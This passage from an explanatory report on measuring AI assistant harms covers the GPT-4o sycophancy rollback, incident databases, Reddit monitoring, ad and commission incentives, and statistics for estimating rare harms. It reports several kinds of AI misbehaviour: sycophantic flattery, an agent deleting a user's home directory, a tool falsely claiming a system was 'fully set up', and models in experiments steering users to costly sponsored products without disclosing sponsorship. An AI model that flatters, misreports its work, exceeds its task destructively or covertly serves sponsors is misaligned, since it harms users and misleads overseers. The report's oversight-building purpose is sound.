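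Using ratings in training also makes them less useful as a check. If a model has learned to flatter because flattery earns a thumbs-up, a rise in thumbs-up ratings can't show whether its answers have improved.

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, in which staff run the model on prepared sets of questions, raised little concern about the new model's behaviour. In A/B tests, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

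The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of its launch process.

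OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few testers felt uneasy. It launched the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". None of the test results measured what was bothering the testers, so they gave no reason to dismiss the objection. The decision is still easy to understand, since the objection was vague and some of the good results came from real users. Before overruling the testers, OpenAI could have asked them for examples and written a test for whatever the examples had in common.

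The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The detection lag was about three days and the response lag about two. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a five-day fault could reach many of them.

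Users noticed the update even though OpenAI had expected it to be fairly subtle and had not announced it. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to announce such updates, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

### Why a subtler fault could have stayed hidden

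ChatGPT's sycophancy was unusually easy to catch. Users could see it in a single reply, it seemed to affect all kinds of users, and it arrived suddenly enough for people to remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. It also made for funny or alarming screenshots. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count, showing OpenAI that many people had the same complaint.

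Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit threads from about the same time, in which people described severe mental health crises and "spiritual delusions" that seemed to involve ChatGPT. Many of these cases had been going on for weeks, so the April update could not fully explain them. When they wrote in June 2025, OpenAI had published no comparable account of that problem. They accept that it was probably harder to fix than sycophancy, which OpenAI could remove by restoring an old model. But they think long personal stories on Reddit were less effective than thousands of similar tweets at showing that the product had a general fault.

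Suppose the April update had also given ChatGPT a slight preference for one bank. The prepared questions would not have revealed it unless someone had included savings accounts and checked the answers against current rates. Users in the A/B test would have liked a clear recommendation of a familiar bank, and the expert testers would have found nothing odd about its tone. Hardly anyone would have posted a screenshot, because the advice would have looked sensible. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI would have had no more reason to suspect the bank recommendations than on launch day, and the same could have been true a year later.

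### Incident databases and Reddit

People outside the AI companies have to rely on public sources, and the best-known are databases of AI incidents. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database holds more than 1,600 reports and the OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents. Contributors submit reports to the AI Incident Database from news, industry and academic sources, while the OECD uses language models to find incidents in international news.

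Relying on the news adds another hurdle, because a journalist has to find the harm worth covering. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told TIME that all reporting worldwide covers only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI. He also attributes part of the recent rise in incidents to closer media attention (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, partly because news stories about scams tend to name the platform where a scam circulated but not the AI tool behind it. An analyst calculating a reporting ratio for each assistant would have to leave those incidents out.

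These databases are useful for harms that happen as events, such as a deepfake scam or a driverless car crash, but the savings advice produces no distinct event to record. Simon Mylius, a researcher who helped build a tool that sorts the database's incidents by type and severity, told Booth that harms such as the loss of privacy are "less obvious when an individual incident happens" but become significant when added up. Mylius is also working on interpreting the reports with techniques from disease surveillance, which could help to separate a real increase from a burst of news coverage. That would improve the analysis of incidents already in the database, but it would not add the ones that journalists never heard about.

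Reddit posts can describe harms that journalists haven't reported. Rowe and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, covering January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI or serious worry about it, and then to help sort them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Some of these, such as grief at losing an AI companion, had no direct equivalent in the expert lists of AI harms they reviewed.

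The filter's accuracy is less certain than its headline scores suggest. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. About 70% of the accepted posts were really about AI harm. The paper also reports that the filter caught 97% of harm posts, but this figure comes from the same evenly split sample and implies that one of the 50 rejected posts was about harm. In the full collection, the filter rejected up to nine times as many posts as it accepted. If it missed harm posts at the same rate there, it could have caught only about 80% of them, although one missed post is too few for a firm estimate.

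The method is fast. Posts about grief rose within days of OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025, and again when it retired the model permanently in February 2026. Rowe and colleagues argue that this kind of monitoring can cut the time to detect harm from months to days. But these spikes are an easy test, because OpenAI knew when it had withdrawn the model. A better example of what the method can find is the steep rise in early 2026 in posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's computer. One user found that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Another got repeated assurances from an AI tool that a system was "fully set up", then tested it and found that the tool had never set up part of it.

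The second user only found out by testing. People with the same problem who never ran a test had nothing to post, so Reddit can't show how many of them there were. The posts are heavily skewed towards problems people notice. Forty-five percent carried the label "user frustration", which covers complaints about paywalls and minor annoyances as well as serious disruption. Reddit users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general population. Posts can alert a company to a new problem within days, but a lack of posts about savings advice would be no reason to think the advice was good.

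### Asking people to report

Dai and colleagues propose a more deliberate system in which people would report bad experiences with one named AI product. An administrator would analyse the reports together over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. For ChatGPT, a report might contain the conversation and a short explanation. If many reports showed dangerous sycophancy, OpenAI would restore the previous model and examine why its own tests had failed. When they wrote, they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

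How well a reporting system works depends a lot on who runs it. The company that makes the assistant knows when it changed the model and can correct a fault immediately, but it can also define the system's scope too narrowly or ignore the results. A regulator or charity would be freer to publish what it found, but it would have little information beyond the reports and could only press the company to act.

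*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which people use to report suspected side effects of medicines to the medicines regulator. The adapted scheme would cover mental health harms linked to AI, especially delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. Clinicians who see these patients can't see the inner workings of the model, and the company that has the conversations lacks clinical expertise. The paper also recommends that doctors who assess a new case of psychosis ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs.

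That question would help with the second step in the table, linking the harm to the product, which patients may be in no condition to do themselves. The filing step would still need work because clinicians have no agreed definition of a case. The scheme would also not count people who use chatbots heavily without coming to harm, so it could not show how risky heavy use is. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that dramatic cases are the most likely to reach journalists and medical journals, and a formal scheme would probably have some of the same bias.

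A Yellow Card scheme works best when a professional sees the harmed person. Someone who wrongly believes they don't qualify for a benefit may eventually visit an advice charity, and an adviser could ask where the idea came from and pass the case on, as Citizens Advice's local offices did with PPI. The scheme would work less well for people who earned £20 too little interest, because no professional routinely checks for that.

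For those people, collecting records is more promising than collecting complaints. Dai and colleagues describe Fairfare, a project that gathers pay data from drivers who work for ride-hailing apps. Many drivers suspected they were underpaid, but only pooled data could show whether the problem was general. That data later influenced legislation. A similar project could ask volunteers which savings account their assistant recommended and what interest they now earn, whether or not they felt badly treated. The volunteers would not be a random sample of users, and someone would first have to think of asking about savings.

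## Choosing which harms to look for

A worry like "AI gives bad financial advice" is too vague to count. One reviewer might include every outdated interest rate and another only advice that cost someone money, so they would reach different totals from the same conversations. Someone first has to define what qualifies as a case and which conversations could have contained one.

### From a worry to a question

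Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a format called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. Together, these form the question "Among these subjects with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen per period?" The table shows the paper's worked example, on self-harm, beside a question about savings advice.

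| Part | Self-harm | Savings advice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and AI chatbots | Conversations between UK users and one named assistant |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The user asks where to keep savings |
| Risk event | The chatbot encourages these thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them | The assistant recommends an account paying at least half a percentage point less than the best comparable one that day, without giving a reason |
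| Timeframe | A calendar year | A month, split by model version |

It is easy to forget to count the opportunities for harm, which the paper calls exposure. Without that count, a rise in harmful conversations could mean either that the assistant got worse or that more people are using it.

Mengesha and colleagues compared self-harm cases in 2024 and 2025, starting with incident databases, which can only give a minimum count. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The twelve entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, and nearly all of those cases came from two entries that summarised a general problem. After removing duplicates and summaries from the OECD's monitor, they were left with one case for 2024 and four for 2025.

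They made more progress with figures from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to their estimate of weekly US chatbot users, which rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated from OpenAI's tests that ChatGPT's default model replied badly in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying each month's conversations by that month's rate gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

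The total therefore rose by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%, a pattern the paper calls "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave that label a weight of 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating", which would mean the rate rose along with the total.

The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because it takes OpenAI's percentages for "challenging" conversations, on which a model presumably fails more often, and applies them to every conversation on the subject. The fall in the rate is more reliable, because the same exaggeration affects both years.

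Comparing calendar years also hides changes within each year. The paper's figures imply about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025, with far more in between. Someone who read only that harm rose by two thirds would think the problem was getting worse at the end of 2025, when the weekly number had returned to about its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within one period. Assistants change with each new model, so a month or a model version is usually a better period to use.

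The savings question needs more definitions before two reviewers can agree on the answer. A "comparable" account should give the same access to the money and the same deposit protection, and be open to that customer. Reviewers need the interest rates from the day of the conversation. They should also exclude users who asked for something else, such as a bank with a branch nearby. The half-point cut-off is arbitrary, but if the company publishes it, others can argue for a different one. A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues treat many near misses for each full match as a sign that the question needs loosening.

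To work out how many people lost money, investigators also need to know how many of the UK adults who asked an assistant where to keep savings moved money into a poorly paying account within three months. Finding this out would require a survey or bank records. To detect a tilt towards one bank among several equally good ones, they need to measure what share of recommendations each bank receives.

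### Candidate harms and their traces

Incident databases are a poor source for a list of harms. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 recorded incidents to identify six ways AI causes harm, but left out harms that rarely appear as separate incidents. Hoffmann's examples include students' overreliance on AI and the effects of AI companions on relationships. Lists by ethicists are broader. One from 2024, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026), includes emotional dependence, undue trust, and assistants that influence users for the benefit of developers or third parties.

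An investigator also needs to know where each harm would leave evidence. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| Harm | Trace | Where to find it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong money advice | A recommendation worse than others available that day; lower returns or an unclaimed benefit | Conversations; bank and benefit records | None in the chat; a year or more in the records |
| Wrong legal advice | A wrong statement of the law; a missed deadline or abandoned claim | Conversations; tribunal and advice charity files | Weeks to years |
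| Wrong health advice | Advice that contradicts medical guidance; a late diagnosis or stopped medicine | Conversations; medical records | Days to years |
| Flattery that confirms bad decisions | Agreement with whichever side of a dispute the user takes | Paired tests with opposite users; follow-up surveys | None in tests; months in users' lives |
| Emotional dependence | Longer and more frequent use, with less contact with other people | Usage records for the same person; surveys | Months |
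| Loss of skill | Worse work when the assistant is unavailable | Exams and tests without the assistant | Months to years |
| Missed signs of distress | A reply that ignores a user's mention of danger | Conversations | None |
| Steering towards paid products | Sponsored products recommended more often than equally good rivals | Many conversations together; advertising and sales records | None, but visible only in total |

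Loss of skill is the hardest harm to find in transcripts. When a student who can no longer write an essay unaided asks for one and gets good work back, the conversation looks like a success. Emotional dependence is visible only if someone links one person's sessions over months, which conflicts with the privacy limits that Skumanich and Kim want. A company that searches only its transcripts will therefore tend to find wrong advice and conclude that it is the main problem.

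### Start with what the seller earns

No company can investigate all of these at once, and the PPI case suggests where to begin. Sellers earned high commissions on a product that paid out little to its buyers, which would have been reason enough to send in mystery shoppers even without a single complaint. A company that deploys an assistant can similarly ask what it gets paid for, and whether it would still get paid if the assistant served the user badly.

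Advertising is the most visible candidate. In February, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI announced that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads around its AI search summaries and, in some markets, inside them, while Anthropic has promised to keep ads and unsolicited product placements out of conversations with Claude.

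In January, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) to label ads and not to let them influence answers. The system that chooses ads runs separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). If that separation holds, ChatGPT's ordinary answers lack the direct link between payment and advice that PPI sales staff had. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96% of placements the advertiser was not among the sources cited in the answer. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a weak test because an answer can recommend a product without citing its seller.

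OpenAI has also changed its ad rules. In January it said ads could not appear near topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and the rules had changed four times since March, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. SE Ranking found ads on 29% of healthcare prompts. OpenAI still says its guardrails help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable users, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). An investigator could compare replies on a topic just before and just after each rule change.

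Ads may not reach everyone equally. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an experiment by Emma Lurie and colleagues, who set up 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income, so an account with $50,000 more income would have roughly a third of the odds. This is a reason to include plenty of poorer users in any sample, though it doesn't show that OpenAI targeted poorer people or that the ads hurt them.

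#### Commissions

The closest parallel with PPI is an assistant that recommends products on which its operator earns a commission. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 23 models acting as flight-booking assistants, whose standing instructions suggested, but did not require, that they favour certain airlines. When a user asked for a recommendation, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

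Models recommended the expensive option 64% of the time to users who appeared well off and 49% of the time to those who appeared poor. In other scenarios, models rarely lied about a product but often did not disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory loan in 71% of trials. The loan resembles PPI more than the flights do, because the buyer may not discover the problem for months.

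These experiments don't show that any company gives its assistant such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which tried to reproduce the flight results, warns that small choices in test setup can change the measured percentages a lot. It also found that a short request for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A suspicious user could make that request, but most users would have no reason to. In an earlier experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people struggled to spot ads placed within a chatbot's answers and rated answers with unlabelled ads more highly.

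Two newer arrangements deserve early attention because separating ads from answers doesn't address them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. Like a bank's PPI salesperson, the agent answers the customer's questions on behalf of the company that wants the sale. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines another arrangement, in which advertisers can place ads in the material an assistant reads when it uses an outside tool. The user may see only the resulting recommendation.

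#### Engagement

OpenAI also promised in January not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". That matters because a company with a target for time spent would gain from flattery and emotional dependence. But advertisers pay OpenAI per thousand views or per click, so more conversations can still bring in more money even without such a target. An auditor should ask which figures managers use to approve a launch or award a bonus.

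The figures OpenAI has chosen to publish would not show whether its advertising harms users. In March it called the early results encouraging because trust measures had not changed and few users dismissed the ads. Payment protection insurance (PPI) would probably have done well on both measures for years, since many buyers trusted their bank and didn't know they had the policy.

OpenAI is better equipped to measure what advertisers gain. It is working with partners on experiments that compare geographic areas to estimate how many extra purchases ads cause. If such an experiment found that ads had led to a thousand extra insurance sales, someone could also check how many of the buyers were eligible to claim.

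### Where the comparison with PPI breaks down

A regulator could find a sale of payment protection insurance (PPI) in the seller's records, check it against a written rule and work out what the buyer had paid. Savings advice from an AI assistant may break no rule and leave no sale in the AI company's records, and any loss occurs at a bank that doesn't know about the conversation.

Steering users towards paid products still fits well, because the purchase has a price and the advertiser usually has a record of it. Some places also have a legal standard. Wu and colleagues point out that US regulators already treat a ranking that appears neutral as deceptive if it conceals that companies paid for their positions. Wrong money advice fits when the question has a clear answer, such as whether the user is eligible for a state benefit, but someone has to connect the conversation with what the user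 did next. Legal and health questions often have a right answer too, although the loss is harder to value in money. For missed signs of distress, the conversation is a record and the company can write a standard for a good reply, but a refund would not put the harm right.

Flattery, emotional dependence and loss of skill seldom involve a rule to apply or a sum to repay, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every evening is worse off. Evidence on these harms has to come mainly from comparing how different groups of users fare over time.

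Assistants also change much faster than insurance policies did. The exclusions that caused trouble in 1997 still caused it in 2005, so a review of current sales revealed a good deal about past sales. In the self-harm example, the estimated share of bad replies fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October. A finding about an assistant therefore needs a model version attached, and may be out of date before a regulator publishes it.

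The largest difference may be the amount of good that assistants do. Suppose a user has £4,000 in an account that pays no interest, and an assistant recommends one that pays 3.5% when the best pays 4%. The user gains £140 a year but misses out on another £20. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must subtract the harm an AI system prevents, and anyone deciding whether to withdraw the assistant should count the £140. But the company can correct the recommendation without withdrawing the assistant, so it should still count the missed £20 as a harm.

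### Harms that nobody put on the list

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their format will not identify new kinds of harm. A company can do well on every question it has written and still miss a harm that none of them covers, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when no launch test measured sycophancy.

The simplest way to catch harms that nobody thought to look for is to have people read a random sample of conversations without a checklist. Each reader judges whether the user would be worse off for acting on the reply. It helps to choose readers with different expertise, since a debt adviser and a nurse will notice different mistakes. If they recognised every example, readers of 500 conversations would have a 99% chance of finding at least one case of a harm that occurs in one conversation in a hundred, but only a 22% chance for a harm that occurs in one in two thousand.

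Clustering extends the search to far more conversations. A program groups conversations with similar content, and people read a few from each group and name the group. A group that nobody expected, or one that doubles in size after an update, is a good reason to write a new question. But programs tend to group conversations by topic, so good and bad savings advice would end up in the same group. Investigators can partly get round this by counting how often the assistant recommends each brand within a group, which would reveal a tilt towards one bank.

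Investigators should also test the list on new material. Hoffmann did this with the six harm mechanisms, sorting a new random set of 200 incidents to see whether the categories still applied. With an assistant, any harmful conversation that fits no row of the table may need a new row. This test would still miss loss of skill, because neither a reader nor a clustering program would find anything wrong in the transcripts. To find such harms, a company has to ask teachers, employers and users what people can no longer do without the assistant.

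## Sampling conversations and correcting for classifier error

Once investigators have written down a question, such as how often an assistant recommends a low-interest savings account, they can estimate the answer from a sample. They decide which conversations the question covers and whether to count conversations or users, draw a random sample, label it, and calculate the prevalence and margin of error. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called on AI companies to publish how often each kind of harm occurs, and argued that this "only requires analyzing a small sample". A small sample is enough for common harms, but rare ones need a large sample, which in practice means using a classifier and correcting for its mistakes.

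### Deciding what to count

A sample represents only the conversations that could have been selected. If the company excludes deleted chats, the estimate doesn't cover them, and people may be especially likely to delete chats about debt or illness. Anyone who publishes a prevalence figure should list the kinds of conversations excluded from sampling.

Estimates of how common a harm is can differ several times over depending on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users, but only 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the estimates were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The share of users is higher because one qualifying message in a week is enough to count the person. One company's share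 of users therefore can't be meaningfully compared with another's share of messages.

### How many conversations to read

If 30% of conversations are bad, the chance that a reviewer reads 20 at random and finds no bad ones is 0.7^20, or about 0.08%. If only 1 in 10,000 is bad, those 20 will almost certainly all look fine, and the reviewer would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding a bad one.

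The figure of 30,000 comes from a shortcut known as the rule of three. If a share *p* of conversations is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials, sets this chance equal to a chosen error level to find the highest rate still compatible with having seen nothing. With an error level of 5%:

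(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A reviewer who finds no harm in 1,000 random conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below about 3 in 1,000. If 60 million people a week each have one conversation about savings, as in the earlier example, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would still mean 180,000 harmful conversations a week.

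Drug regulators require the same rule when a trial has recorded no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also applies to subgroups, where smaller samples leave higher rates possible. If only 50 of the 1,000 conversations came from pensioners, the reviewer could rule out only rates above about 6% for them.

Estimating how common the harm is takes many more conversations than finding one case to confirm it exists, as the last column of this table shows.

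| Share of conversations that are bad | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Needed to estimate the share to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 220 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 960,000 |

For the rare harms, the last column always works out to about 96 bad conversations. The precision depends on how many of these the reviewers find, and it hardly changes whether the assistant has a million conversations or a billion.

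### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier could process 960,000 conversations, but when a harm is rare, as in the savings example, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that in a million conversations about household money, the assistant wrongly tells 1,000 users that they don't qualify for a state benefit, a prevalence of 0.1%. Suppose also that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

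| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, or about 8%.

Published accuracy figures often hide this problem because developers test classifiers on sets in which harm is common. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could detect hidden manipulation in other models' replies. Half of the test replies were manipulative, so most of GPT-4.1's flags could be correct. The share of correct flags fell sharply when the paper recalculated the results for a prevalence of 5%. Many harms from AI assistants are probably much rarer than 5%.

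### Correcting the flagged rate

If investigators know how often the classifier errs, they can work backwards from the flags to the true prevalence. The flagged rate has two parts, the harmful conversations the classifier catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

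prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the benefits example, the flagged rate is 1.089%, so the corrected prevalence is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates investigators put into the formula. Suppose they assume a specificity of 99% when the true figure is 98.9%. The classifier flags 10,989 harmless conversations, the flagged rate rises to 1.189%, and the formula gives 0.21%, about double the true rate. If the true specificity is instead 99.1%, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of reviews of scientific papers, set such results to zero. Investigators who did the same here would report no harm when there were 1,000 cases.

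Mistakes about sensitivity matter much less. If we assumed the classifier caught 90% of harmful conversations when it really caught 80%, the estimate would fall only from 0.1% to 0.089%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Pinterest writes the classifier's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches roughly a tenth of the measured prevalence.

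Investigators have to estimate the classifier's error rates from conversations that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in those rates as well as in the flagged rate. For a rare harm, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 labelled harmless conversations, and the prevalence estimate would still have a margin of about 0.11 points either way. In this example, having people read 38,000 random conversations and count the harmful ones would be more precise than using the classifier, with a margin of 0.03 points.

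The correction is more useful for common harms, or when false alarms are much rarer than the harm. Lee and colleagues also show that it works even if the share of harmful cases differs between the labelled set and ordinary traffic, provided the classifier's error rates are the same in both. Those rates may differ if the test cases are obvious and users produce borderline ones that are harder to classify. Dobi and colleagues, who study Pinterest posts rather than conversations, therefore measure the classifier's errors on posts drawn by the same random method as the main sample.

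The results of a classifier that never flags anything cannot be corrected. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen formula becomes zero divided by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic quality check failed none of 100 test conversations, while people who read the transcripts found 23 distinct defects.

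The coffee system's trouble was partly that it recorded possible bugs in the wrong category. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model that scored the transcripts noted possible bugs in 125. It had no category for mistakes with the customer's basket or order confirmation, so it scored 113 of 114 notes about them under "brand voice", and those scores did not feed into the check that could fail a conversation. Someone reading a few of the model's written reasons might have found this in an afternoon.

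### Using the classifier to decide what people read

A better use for an imperfect classifier is stratified sampling, in which the classifier divides the conversations into groups, or strata, and people read some from each. In the benefits example, reviewers with time for 10,000 conversations could read 2,000 flagged ones and 8,000 unflagged ones, then scale up each result to the size of its group.

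| Group | Conversations | Read by people | Harmful ones found | Estimated harmful ones in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,890 | 2,000 | 165 | 898 |
| Not flagged | 989,110 | 8,000 | 1 | 124 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 166 | 1,022 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.10%, plus or minus about 0.03 percentage points. A simple random sample would need more than 50,000 conversations to be as precise. The estimate doesn't rely on assumed values for the classifier's sensitivity or specificity, because people checked both groups.

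Reviewers need to read unflagged conversations as well as flagged ones. The single case they found among the 8,000 unflagged conversations represents 124 others and accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. If they had found none, the upper bound from the rule of three would still have been about 370 missed cases.

Scaling up is essential because dividing the 166 cases by the 10,000 conversations read would give a prevalence of 1.66%, sixteen times too high. *RealCompanion* (2026), a collection of real conversations for testing how well assistants use what they know about a person, contains both randomly drawn messages and messages chosen because they needed memory of earlier chats. It calculates rates for ordinary traffic only from the random messages, because a rate from the mixture would describe neither group.

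How to divide the reading between groups depends on how rare the harm is. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting by reading the same proportion of every group. In its main tests, more elaborate corrections then reduced the average squared error by only 1 to 5%. But those tests covered common outcomes, such as which of two answers people prefer. In the benefits example, reading the same proportion of every group would put only 109 of the 10,000 readings in the flagged group, and the margin of error would be hardly smaller than a simple random sample's.

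Reading extra flagged conversations is therefore worthwhile for rare harms, but Liu and colleagues warn that uneven sampling can backfire when a classifier is confidently wrong. Reading mostly unflagged conversations, as in the table, is a reasonable safeguard against this.

Pinterest uses a finer version of the same idea. A post's chance of selection rises with its views and risk score, and Dobi and colleagues weight each result to cancel out this preference. Even the lowest-scoring post has a small chance of selection. In three policy areas, using risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of six to eleven. In a simulation, a moderate preference for risky posts cut the margin of error by nearly half, but an extreme preference made it almost three times as wide as the moderate one did, because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weights. Pinterest's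 measured prevalence correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that relied on reports would have reached different conclusions about prevalence.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many cheap labels with a few reliable ones is prediction-powered inference. Statisticians also abbreviate it to PPI, which has nothing to do with the insurance. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the classifier's average over a large set, then subtract its average error on a smaller random set that people have labelled:

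estimate = (flagged rate in the large set) − (flagged rate in the labelled set − true rate in the labelled set)

Suppose investigators want to know how often an assistant quotes a savings rate without saying when it checked the rate. The classifier flags 22% of 100,000 conversations. People then label a random 1,000 of those 100,000. The classifier flagged 235 of this sample, and the people mark 215. The classifier therefore overcounted by 20, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22% − 2% = 20%.

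The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 21.5%. But the classifier flagged 23.5% of the labelled conversations and only 22% of the large set, which suggests that the labelled set happened to contain too many cases. The correction adjusts for that. If the classifier wrongly flagged 40 of the 1,000 labelled conversations and missed 20 cases, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points either way, compared with 2.5 for the human labels alone. Reducing the margin to 1.5 points with human labels alone would have taken well over twice as many labels.

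The method does badly on the benefits example. With 10,000 randomly chosen human labels, its margin would be about 0.2 points, three times that of the human labels alone, because the classifier's false alarms vary more from sample to sample than the rare harm does. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness and adjusts how much the estimate relies on the classifier. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes the adjusted version, in slightly simplified notation:

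estimate = true rate in the labelled set + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the labelled set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. The best value in the benefits example is about 0.08, which narrows the margin of error by only about 4% compared with human labels alone. Prediction-powered inference suits warning signs that appear in a fair share of conversations, but for rare harms it can't replace reading extra flagged conversations.

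### When reviewers disagree

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes and disagree. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies in serious mental health conversations, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If a harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations, reviewers who wrongly mark one harmless conversation in a thousand would roughly double the estimate, as a classifier with the same false positive rate would.

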